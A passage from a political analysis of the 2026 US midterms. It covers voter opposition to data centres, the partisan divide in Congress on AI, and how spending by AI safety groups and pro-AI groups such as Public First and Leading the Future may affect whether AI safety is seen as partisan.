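Local ballot measures let people vote on data centres without choosing a party, and voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 of them across ten states. In South Carolina, a Democrat won a Senate seat after calling her opponent "Data Center Darline". Members of Congress are more divided. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives Republicans an average score of 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, on a scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). The ballot measures show that a demand to restrain the AI industry can win across party lines, at least when people expect to live next to the result, which is not the case with tests for dangerous capabilities.

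The election will make it harder to find champions in both parties. Four of the five Republicans whom Public First supported won't be in the next Congress, and the Republicans who survived the Democratic wave mostly hold safe seats, so they have more reason to fear a primary challenger than a Democrat. If Toscano and Stone are right about Trump's strongest states, some of these Republicans could gain from defending state AI laws. But several of the federal safety bills would override those laws, so a member could please voters in those states by opposing a safety bill.

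### Did the safety groups' money deepen the divide?

Safety groups' spending may make AI safety look more partisan, which many of their supporters want to avoid. By late October, groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats, according to Rouhandeh. One of Tomorrow Together's leaders had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. A Republican who sees those advertisements may not care that Public First is a separate network that supports some Republicans, especially when a widely used tracker lists both Public First and Tomorrow Together as "pro-safety".

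A different weakness of Public First is that much of its money comes from Anthropic, a company the proposed rules would cover. This gives critics such as Sacks a new reason to talk about regulatory capture. In Robison's experiments on party cues, mentioning lobbying or donations usually made people less willing to follow their own party. Voters could similarly distrust a Republican who supports testing after Public First has run ads for him, even if he always held that view.

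Safety groups can reply that the industry put up money first. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, ten months before the primary in which it spent heavily against Bores. Any state legislator considering a similar law could see that it might draw the same kind of spending against them. If nobody had spent money on the other side, legislators might have concluded that it was safer not to regulate AI.

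This is a good reason for safety groups to defend their allies, but it doesn't show that their spending left AI safety's political coding unchanged. The groups that want stronger safeguards also outspent the Tech Right by more than half. Pro-AI groups split their spending between the parties more evenly than the sceptics split their attacks. Rouhandeh reports that pro-AI groups spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats.

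This money probably didn't change how voters see AI safety, because so many of the advertisements were about something else. Politicians are more likely to have noticed it, since they follow who funds which candidates. Given how Public First's candidates did, some Republicans may decide that supporting safeguards won't protect them. But the Republicans backed by Leading the Future lost all three of their competitive races, so opposing safeguards didn't protect them either.
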